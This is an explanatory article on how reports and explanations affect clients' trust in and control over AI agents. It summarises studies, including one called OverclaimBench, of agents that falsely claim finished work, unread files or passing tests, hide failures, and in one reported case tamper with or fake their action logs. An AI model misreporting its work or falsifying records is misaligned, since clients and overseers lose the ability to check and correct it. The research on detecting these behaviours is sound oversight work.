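# How Reports and Explanations Affect Trust in Automated Services and Control over Them

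## Delegated services, their reports and how trust is measured

A delegated service is an automated system that carries out tasks for someone instead of only advising them. The client is the person or organisation that the system acts for and that bears the consequences. Autopilots and programs that pay a household's bills are both delegated services. The most prominent examples today are AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that plan a task, operate websites, files and other software, and return finished work. The work usually comes with some kind of report, which is often all the client reads about how the agent did the job.

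Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, describe a woman named Maya whose agent rebooks a cheaper flight for her sister's wedding and does three other chores before she finishes her morning coffee. She approves all four with a tap. Suppose the message on her phone reads "Rebooked your flight, saved $60". She does not learn from it that the new fare excludes a checked bag, or that the plane lands two hours after the ceremony begins. But most such bookings may be fine, and checking every one would take up the time the agent saved her. The question is whether reports like this help clients trust a service as far as it deserves, or lead them to supervise less without giving them more control.

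Much of the available evidence is about systems that recommend something and leave the decision to a person, not about delegated services. Wheeler and colleagues treat delegating a whole task as distinct, because the system also plans and carries out the steps. In their survey of 289 US adults with some experience of AI, respondents often wanted an agent to do a large part of the work but wanted to keep some involvement, oversight or final authority themselves. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried out nine agent systems for *When Should Users Check?* and found that few gave users much involvement or control. Most ran the entire sequence on their own and left the user to confirm at the end.

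### Four kinds of report

An explanation gives the reason for a system's recommendation or action, such as "I chose this flight because it was the cheapest with one stop." A work summary, such as Maya's message, is a short account of one finished task, usually written by the agent that did it. An action log is the surrounding software's record of each step the agent took, including the pages it opened, the filters it set and the fare it bought. An audit report assesses a service over many tasks and is produced by either the provider or an outside examiner. For a booking agent, it might give the share of 2,000 test bookings that matched the customer's request.

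An agent that has misunderstood its task may repeat the misunderstanding in both its explanation and its summary. The software writes the action log independently of the agent's account, so a client or researcher can check the account against the log. An overclaim is a statement in a report that the agent's own action log contradicts, such as "I confirmed the baggage allowance" when the log contains no visit to the baggage page. An audit report avoids the problem of an agent describing its own work, but it provides only a rate. Maya cannot tell from a rate of 97% whether today's booking is among the other 3%.

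A silent error is a mistake in a result that looks complete and passes the visible checks. The flight that lands too late is an example, because the confirmation number is valid, the payment went through, and the summary may be entirely true. Honest reporting therefore does not rule out silent errors, and comparing the summary with the log would not catch this one.

Products can combine different kinds of report. Among the agents that Zhou and colleagues examined, some showed each step as a clickable item linked to a screenshot, others placed the activity record inside the screenshots with a slider to move through it, and a few offered only a replay of the screen, with no log. The display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) interleaved summaries with the list of an agent's steps, so a person reads the record of the work and a commentary on it together.

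### Trust, reliance, supervision and control

Automation researchers distinguished trust from behaviour long before language models existed. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent could be a machine or a person. For a client of a delegated service, trust amounts to the belief that the service will do the task well. Reliance is acting on that belief, for example by accepting a result without checking it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour such as reliance only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, and a client who distrusts an agent may still accept its booking because the fare expires in ten minutes.

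Stated trust can be only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely correlated with how often they followed the AI's recommendation at r = 0.425. The questionnaire therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a study that measures only ratings would leave most of that variation unexplained.

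Trust can also be too high or too low. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also define "resolution" as how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. For example, an agent might book nearly all domestic flights correctly but make mistakes on many trips with several airlines, averaging 90% correct. A client who feels 90% sure of every booking has the right level of trust overall but no resolution. Calibrated trust in the full sense needs both properties, so that it is high where the service is reliable and low where it is not.

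The standard terms for faulty use of automation come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished misuse from disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the people involved, who are left with whatever tasks are not automated. A client whose only part in a booking is one tap at the end is close to that position.

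Supervision is the checking and monitoring that the client does before, during or after a task. Trust is meant to replace some of it. Lee and See observe that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical", and nobody would delegate anything otherwise. A fall in checking is therefore not evidence of harm by itself, but it does harm when the client trusts the service more than its reliability warrants.

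Control is the client's actual ability to change, stop or reverse what the service does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) connects monitoring with the overseer's knowledge of the system's state and outputs, the risks and the available interventions. An overseer can monitor closely and still have no intervention available. Suppose Maya reads the whole log and notices the arrival time, but the airline will neither change nor refund her ticket. She has supervised the service thoroughly without having any control. If she could cancel for free until midnight, she would have control even if she never read the log. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), sets a standard that demands both supervision and control, counting human oversight as effective only if the person's involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

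Felt control, the client's own rating of how much control they have, can differ from actual control. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, discusses a large field experiment in which consent screens with more transparency and more choices led people to allow more use of their data. The extra permissions might reflect better understanding, or merely "reassurance produced by the appearance of control". Likewise, a long, well-organised report might improve the client's understanding or merely reassure them.

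### Measuring reliance

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can measure it if they know which results were right. Overreliance is the share of wrong results that the client accepts, and underreliance is the share of right results that the client rejects. Researchers need both measures, because a client who accepts everything has an underreliance of 0% but an overreliance of 100%. Even so, of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Raees and Papangelis also concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely appropriately.

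One way to combine the two rates comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought it to the oversight of AI, where the overseer's job is to pick out the faulty outputs. The measure is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right results accepted) − z(share of wrong results accepted)

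The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% is at the middle, so z is 0. For 80% it is about 0.84, for 95% about 1.64, and for 20% about −0.84. The conversion stretches the scale near its ends, where each further percentage point is harder to gain.

The formula is based on a model in which each result gives the client an impression of how sound it is. Impressions of right results form one bell curve and impressions of wrong results form another, and the client accepts whatever lies above a cut-off. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and a d′ of zero means the client cannot tell right results from wrong ones. d′ does not depend on where the client puts the cut-off. *Measuring the Human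 Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes overreliance as a cut-off too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The basic version of the model assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, which may not be true of real impressions. Analysts also add half a case to each count because z is infinite at rates of 0% and 100%, which are common when a test contains few errors.

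Measured values of d′ can be low. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. When an AI system contradicted a person's own judgement, people took its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and about 20% where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.43. People were somewhat more likely to take good advice than bad, but they mostly kept their original judgement.

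That comparison depends on knowing what people thought before the advice, and Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built their measures on the same information. Their complaint about plain acceptance rates is that a person who accepts correct advice may have recognised it as correct, or may simply have held the same opinion beforehand. So they have the person decide first, then show the advice, then allow a revision. They leave out every case in which person and system agreed at the start. Two ratios remain:

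- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person held firm.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and 1 on both would be ideal. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and picked the reviews so that half of the AI advice was wrong. The group that saw advice without explanations scored about 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.72 on relative self-reliance. Because so much of the advice was wrong, the low score on AI reliance may not have been stubbornness.

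Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use these measures or the view of reliance behind them, and 20 have participants decide before they see the advice. Every approach in the review assumes that the human makes the final decision and the system only advises. That assumption doesn't hold when a person delegates a task. Maya never chose a flight herself, so there is no initial answer to compare with the agent's, and neither ratio can be calculated. A researcher could have her search for flights first, but then she would have done the job she wanted to hand over.

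If Maya accepts the late flight without having made a first decision before reading the summary, nobody can tell whether she accepted it because of the summary or would have booked the same flight herself. An experiment can partly answer this by giving similar clients the same results with and without a report and comparing what they accept.

### A worked example: 1,000 results

Suppose an agent returns 1,000 results, of which 900 are right. At first the client sees only the results. Later the agent attaches a report to each result, but the agent's accuracy stays the same.

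| | Without reports | With reports |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted (of 900) | 720 (80%) | 855 (95%) |
| Wrong results accepted (of 100) | 50 (50%) | 80 (80%) |
| All results accepted | 770 | 935 |
| Right results rejected | 180 | 45 |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.80 |

A provider would see the third row as a success because acceptance has risen from 770 to 935. But accepted errors have also risen, from 50 to 80, and d′ has fallen slightly, from about 0.84 to 0.80. Trust has increased, insofar as acceptance measures it, but calibration has not improved, because the client tells right from wrong no better than before and is more willing to accept both. The average of the two z-values, which tracks that willingness, rises from 0.42 to 1.24.

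A cruder test that compares only average acceptance with average reliability would not detect this. The service is right 90% of the time, and the client used to accept 77% of its results but now accepts 93.5%, so the averages match more closely than before. Irlenbusch's warning that calibration "cannot be inferred from use, acceptance, disclosure, or delegation alone" applies here.

The reports can leave the client better or worse off, depending on what each kind of mistake costs. With them, the client makes 135 fewer needless rejections but accepts 30 more errors, so the client loses money if an accepted error costs more than 4.5 times as much as a needless rejection. For example, if redoing a satisfactory task costs $20 and an accepted error costs $200, the reports save $2,700 but add $6,000 in losses. If the ratio is below 4.5, the client saves money by being more lenient, even though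 d′ is the same.

Acceptance is also often less clear-cut than in the example. When the result is text, people may keep all of it, edit it lightly, delete parts, or be influenced by it without copying a word, as Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) note in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. Some of their 34 participants appended the AI's answer to their own correct one even where the two conflicted. It is not obvious how to record that in a count of accepted and rejected results. Such a count works well enough for a booking or a payment, which either stands or does not.

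### When checking pays

A client who never checks is not necessarily careless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts it in terms of a reviewer who skims an agent's changes to a file: the skimming is a cost-benefit decision, and when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review is the rational response even for someone who means to be careful. The decision fits on one line. Checking pays when

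p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the result contains an error, q is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss that the client can still avoid by finding it, and c is the cost of the check. (The letter q avoids confusion with d′.) The rule leaves out the harm done when a check marks a correct result as wrong.

Suppose one booking in ten is wrong, a quick check catches 40% of the errors, and each caught error saves $200. The check takes ten minutes, which the client values at $5. Its expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.4 × $200 = $8, so it is worth doing. With the other figures unchanged, checking remains worthwhile as long as the client thinks the chance of an error is above 6.25%.

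Now the agent adds a fluent, reassuring summary, and the client comes to believe that only one booking in fifty is wrong. At that rate a check seems worth only $1.60, so the client reasonably stops checking. If the belief is true, the summary has saved some wasted effort. If one booking in ten is still wrong, the client loses an expected $3 on every task by not checking, and can't discover this without a check. A long run of good results can lower the client's estimate of p in the same way, even without a report.

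A report can also lower the cost of checking. Suppose the summary shows the old and new itineraries side by side and links the arrival time and baggage rule to the airline's page, so that a check now costs $1. Even a client who expects one error in fifty gains from checking, since the expected saving of $1.60 exceeds the cost. The two reports could be equally accurate and pleasant to read, but only this one makes checking worthwhile for that client.

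Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured a related reduction in checking on six document tasks of the kind that financial firms do daily, using four AI models. When a tool gave no sign of its confidence, a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to inspect all of the output. When the tool had to cite its source and state a confidence for each item, the reviewer could inspect the least confident items first and stop after 49% of the output. The remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations but exceeded it in the other three. The method depends on how well stated confidence predicts correctness, and for summaries of real company filings, stated confidence separated correct from incorrect statements barely better than chance.

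The chance that a check catches an error, q, deserves as much attention as the cost of checking. A client who checks every result with q = 0.4 still accepts 60% of the wrong ones. Silent errors lower q because, by definition, they pass the easy checks. At q = 0.1, the $5 check in the example is worth only $2, so a client has no reason to pay for it, even knowing that a tenth of the bookings are wrong. Telling such a client to be more vigilant will not help much, because they need something that makes the error visible.

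L is the term that depends on the client's control. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on agents that act on stored information, proves that a check is wasteful when none of its possible outcomes would change the decision. If nobody can cancel a ticket, checking it cannot change anything, so L is zero however good the report is. L also depends on when the client checks. Zhou and colleagues found that people dealing with agents' mistakes tended to confirm whether the result was right, diagnose where it went wrong, correct that step and have everything after it redone. An error near the start of a long task therefore takes the most time to fix when the client first looks at the end. Their model schedules checks to minimise the expected total time. With 48 participants overseeing agents, this cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single confirmation at the end.

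## How accurate AI agents' reports on their own work are

Before language models, researchers who studied trust in automation mostly assumed that an engineer had designed whatever the operator saw. The engineer chose which readings a control panel showed, and a researcher could vary the panel and measure the effect on trust. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that AI agents do not fit this assumption, because the language model that carries out a task also writes the summary of it.

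Most of the evidence on how accurately agents report their work comes from coding agents, which edit a developer's files and run commands. Their sessions leave detailed action logs, so researchers can check a report against what the agent did. Comparable records of other agents are scarcer. One collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich inspected included the agents' screen actions but none of their text.

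### The plan, the log and the report

A coding session leaves three records. The stated plan is what the agent announces it will do. The action log lists its tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. The final report is the agent's last message to the user. To make the records comparable, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich converted each into a sequence of six action types: reading, writing, executing, using the network, organising (task lists and helper agents) and other. They then calculated:

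Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Omission = 1 − (number of logged actions that the report refers to) / |L|

Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

P, L and R are the sequences of steps in the plan, the log and the report, and |P| is the number of steps in P. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the largest number of steps that appear in the same order in both sequences, with gaps allowed. Divergence is zero when the agent took every planned step in the planned order. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

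Their fourth measure, recoverability, estimates how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. They gave a language model only the report, had it list the actions the report implied, and scored the list with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the list is right) and recall (how much of the log the list covers).

Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit the code that handles dates, run the tests and edit the documentation. In the shared vocabulary, this plan is read, write, execute, write. The agent then makes ten tool calls, but never runs the tests: read, read, read, write, read, write, read, read, write, read. It reports, "I updated the date handling and ran the tests", which contains one claim about writing and one about executing.

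| Measure | Calculation in the example | Example | Mean in real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 1 − 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.357 |
| Omission | 1 − 1/10 | 0.90 | 0.906 |
| Recoverability | precision 1/2, recall 1/10 | 0.17 | 0.202 |
| Repair | 2/2 − 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.105 |

The real figures come from a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects, mostly with Claude Code. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Reports were about equally thin whether or not the work had gone well. Recoverability was unrelated to divergence, and omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. An unusually thin report therefore gives a client little evidence that the work went badly.

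The median repair score was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the score tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to match the log more closely when agents had followed their plans exactly, and the plan more closely when agents had abandoned most of it. The correlation barely changed after Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report. The score compares only the order and type of actions, so a report could resemble the plan and still be true about the result if the agent reached the planned result by another route.

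Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim in a report, and it found 35.3% of claims unsupported. This step failed validation. On a sample of 99 claims, a person checking the same logs agreed with the model only 56% of the time. The model accepted 67% of the sample, compared with 36% for the person. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%, except that it is probably too low because the model was lenient. Their step for extracting plans passed the threshold they had set in advance.

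The hand-checked claims include some that the agents' logs don't support. One agent reported "All tests pass", but it had never run the tests, and the only commands in its log that touched them were text searches. Another agent reported that it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no command to do so.

### Omissions that change what the client should do

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that any summary has to leave out most steps, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Their omission score gives every action the same weight. Only 0.3% of the logged actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. If the reports had named all of these commands and nothing else, omission would have been about 99.7%, but a client worried about lost files would have learned more from them than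 from the actual reports.

An omission from a report matters if the missing fact would change what the client does next. The checking rule p × q × L > c helps identify such omissions. Leaving out forty routine file reads is harmless because it changes none of the rule's terms. If the report leaves out that the agent never ran the tests, the client underestimates p, the chance of an error. If it leaves out which files the agent skipped, the client will not know where to look, which lowers q, the chance that a check finds the error. If it leaves out that a change goes live at midnight, the client may check in the morning, when L, the loss that checking can still prevent, is zero.

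In the real sessions, about 63% of the claims were about actions, 32% were about outcomes such as "the bug is fixed", and only 5% were about something the agent had not done. Many sessions may have had no gap worth mentioning, so the low share alone doesn't show that agents hide gaps in their work. To test whether they do, researchers need tasks in which they know what the agent should have disclosed.

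### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built such a test and called it OverclaimBench. The agent receives a folder of files to review, and the researchers compare its final report with what it read. There are five tasks:

- turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief
- vetting a collection of mathematical proofs
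- auditing the security of a billing service
- reviewing the configuration of a company's computing infrastructure
- deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship

All the files for a task fit within each model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so length did not prevent a full review. The instructions did not pressure the agents to hide anything. The agents were asked to describe how they had scoped the review and could have disclosed a gap in one sentence.

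Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Eight were proprietary, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, and ran in their makers' command-line tools. The other four had open weights and ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

To measure coverage, the researchers identified lines of text that occur in only one file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output of a tool the agent used. Files read by subagents, helpers that an agent can give part of a job, also counted, but seeing a filename did not. This standard is generous, since one line of a thousand-line file is enough. Another language model then received the agent's report and a list of touched and untouched files, and classified what the report disclosed.

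| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run misleading if its report either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap, and 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading. A client sees only the report, and at least 63% of the reports that admitted no gap came from incomplete reviews. That minimum is 622 of 988 reports, which assumes that none of the 366 runs that touched every file produced a report admitting a gap.

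The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, but the models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 10% of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in 66%. Claude Fable 5 made the false claim in 74% of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in 2%. Only false claims count as overclaims, so counting overclaims alone would make Grok-4.6 look far more dependable than it was.

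Each task contained between one and four planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, about 1.8 times the 32.4% that agents missed after touching every file. Part of that difference may reflect harder tasks, because the comparison pools tasks of varying difficulty. Agents missed defects because they had not read the evidence. They reported 83.2% of defects when all the lines needed to identify the defect had reached them, compared with 1.8% when some had not. The false claim did not cause the misses, since runs that disclosed their gaps missed even more defects (76.8%), but it removed the client's reason to look for them.

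In 1,200 further runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them led to more complete reviews but not to more honest reports. Depending on the model, agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete.

None of these rates estimates how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues found that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce it, so they made the collections larger and spread the evidence across connected files. They also designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

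### False claims in real work reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied work that nobody had set up as a test. They sampled 435 reports from the same public collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used and compared each report with the records that preceded it. An unfaithful claim was one that the records contradicted, or one that went beyond what they established. By this standard 162 of the reports, or 37.24%, contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Some claims could not count either way because the evidence was missing, so the true share in the sample may be higher. (The discarded 35.3% from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich is a share of claims, not of reports, so its closeness to this figure means nothing.)

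To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims from conversations in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had then conceded the point. They found four categories, which overlap slightly:

- Overstated task success (69.3%), where the agent announced finished work or working features that its records did not establish.
- Misreported observations (13.3%). One agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14.
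- Faulty technical explanations (12.4%), such as presenting a guess about the cause of a fault as an established fact.
- Misattributed evidence (8.3%). One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version.

These shares describe errors that a user noticed, and errors that are harder to notice may be distributed differently.

In one case, an agent overstated its success in updating a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, sent the result to the project's main repository and reported "Done". But the pull request drew on an outside contributor's separate copy of the code, so nothing in the request had changed. The user saw that it still showed conflicts and objected. The agent sent the work to the main repository again under a different name, which had no effect.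 It then found the contributor's copy, sent the changes there and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

The agent had performed every action it relied on, including the tests. A reader who searched the log for missing steps could have found nothing wrong, because seeing the error requires comparing where the work went with where the client needed it.

After a user challenged a false claim, correcting the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median time was 5.57 minutes, and one case in ten took more than 32. The recorded time includes waiting and does not measure the user's own work. About 40% of the users' messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions. Yang and colleagues caution that the software failures, and not only the inaccurate reports, could have annoyed people.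 These figures do not cover false claims that nobody challenged, which cause problems later or in someone else's work.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang and colleagues searched a larger set of 20,574 sessions for breakdowns between developer and agent, counting only those in which the developer had corrected the agent or pushed back. Smyth and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of these breakdowns. This is a share of the problems developers noticed, while the 37.24% is a share of reports, so the two figures can't be compared directly. According to Yang and colleagues, the same study found that inaccurate self-reporting had increased as a share of breakdowns over time.

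Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into checkable claims, compares each with the earlier records, and returns a judgement with the relevant evidence. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful ones and the baseline caught 60%. About 9% of FaithDetector's alarms were false, compared with 21% for the baseline. In one case that FaithDetector caught and the baseline missed, the agent had claimed that a list had "infinite scroll" when the page loaded more items through a button.

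The result suggests that the records often contain enough information to expose a false claim if each claim is checked against them. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector, and all the data came from public software projects. This kind of detector also can't establish facts missing from the records.

### Failed tasks reported as finished

A client may care less about an agent's individual claims than about whether it admits failure. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) examined this with agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. The paper's main system fully solved 290 of 361 tasks, and its average score was above the human reference. It claimed success at the end of 64 of its 71 failed attempts, and in 61 of those 64 it acknowledged no obstacle. The part of the system that carried out the work had a command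 for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

A much smaller agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, attempted the same tasks and solved only 113, but it declared failure 142 times. When the stronger system claimed success, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 45% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. A client could therefore generally trust the stronger system's claims more, but would get almost no warning when it failed.

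The contrast arises partly from how the stronger system works. A preliminary stage checked each task and correctly refused 20 of the 27 impossible ones, which removed many of the chances to report failure later. The other seven passed this check, and the system falsely claimed success on all of them. Comparing two agents with such different designs also gives only weak evidence that capability itself makes agents less candid. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often reports of incomplete reviews were misleading.

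Some failed runs in the CURA study contained signs of trouble that the agent did not report to the client. In one, the agent wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", then marked the task as done, leaving out information that changes what the client should do. A long run can also be a warning, since claims of success were right 88% of the time when made within the first ten steps but 41% of the time when made after more than fifty.

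In other cases the agent sees no sign of a problem that it could report. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, altered websites so that the usual way of completing a task stopped working. Some altered sites returned a success message without saving anything. In 75% of the failures that the researchers classified across six browser agents, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. On altered sites, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent.

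An agent that relays a forged "Saved" message is not overclaiming, because the message is in its log. This is a silent error, which the agent or the client can find only by reloading the page.

An agent can also have the right evidence and disregard it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents industrial data in which some preliminary checks ruled out the next analysis. For example, a gauge might be too imprecise for its measurements to support any conclusion. Certified experts reviewed a sample of reports from 11 agents at points where the agent should have stopped or changed course. They estimated that the reports acted on the invalid evidence at 47% of these points, with an interval from 31% to 61%. In many logged cases, the agent correctly recorded the failed check, then ran the analysis that the check had ruled out. A client who reads only the recommendation in such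 a report has no reason to suspect the data.

### Why agents might overclaim

The leading explanation for inaccurate reports is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader relies on the final report, "I read 30 of the 50 files" may score lower than a false "I reviewed all the files". Training would then make the model less likely to disclose unfinished work.

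Smyth and colleagues also consider a case in which the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, doing the work and claiming to have done it earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor one over the other. The difference would appear only later, on a tedious task where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

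Some evidence supports this explanation. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of o3, an earlier model that made false claims about its actions. OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe more direct evidence of the mechanism, though from a model that was not reporting on its own work. The model, which was trained to simulate an agent's environment, learned to insert assurances of success into its output. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making the simulation more accurate.

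OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train on impossible tasks and reward honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still produced misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Perhaps the remedy was too narrow, since an impossible task differs from a long and tedious one. It is equally possible that rewards are only part of the cause.

Agents may keep poor track of what they have read, or they may write their summaries from the plan, which is one interpretation of the drift that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured. Neither possibility explains why one agent wrote that it should declare a task infeasible and then marked it done. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would involve training copies of the same model, some with graders that inspect the action log and some with graders that don't, and comparing the copies' reports on unfinished work.

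Letting graders read the log could also give agents a reason to falsify it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, agents that expected a scorer to inspect their records tried out ways to tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, that found clear evidence of fake tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Graders can rely on an action log to judge an agent's reports only if the agent cannot write to the log.

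### What developers report about newer models

AI companies now check whether their own models falsely claim to have completed tasks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores such claims in the safety documents for its Claude 5 models and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI listed "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it observed in GPT-5.6's coding work.

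In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and credits this partly to changes in how it grades the model during reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that grading matters, but OpenAI also changed other things, including the mix of training data, so the effect of grading alone is unknown.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, these later models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also complained that the models declared tasks complete too soon, although OpenAI believes that some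 reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

A missing file changes what a client should do, since the client can often supply it in a minute. OpenAI found that additional instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so at least some of them can be fixed without retraining. However, other software that uses the same model may not include those instructions.

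## How explanations change reliance on a recommendation

An inaccurate report does less damage if its reader notices that something is wrong. For more than twenty years, researchers have tested whether explanations help people notice errors, mostly with systems that only give advice. Some participants see a recommendation with an explanation and others see it without one, so a systematic difference in what the two groups accept comes from the explanation.

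### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments follow similar steps:

1. The researchers choose a task with known answers and assemble a set of cases.
2. They prepare a recommendation for each case and decide how many will be wrong.
3. They randomly assign participants to see the recommendations with or without explanations. Some researchers show every participant both versions instead.
4. The participant usually answers alone first, then sees the recommendation and gives a final answer.
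5. The researchers compare how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants saw an AI model's prediction for each car, and about half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to it. The model was right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce enough clear errors to study. Participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not learn how reliable the model was, whereas a client might do so over several months.

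Some researchers first show people a recommendation without an explanation, to separate the effects of the two. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions about planning meals with diabetes. They answered each question alone, again after seeing an AI's suggestion, and a third time with an added aid such as a text explanation. The suggestion alone changed people's minds about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When participants had been right and the suggestion was wrong, they gave up their right answer in 46% of cases. When they had been wrong and the suggestion was right, they corrected themselves in 42%.

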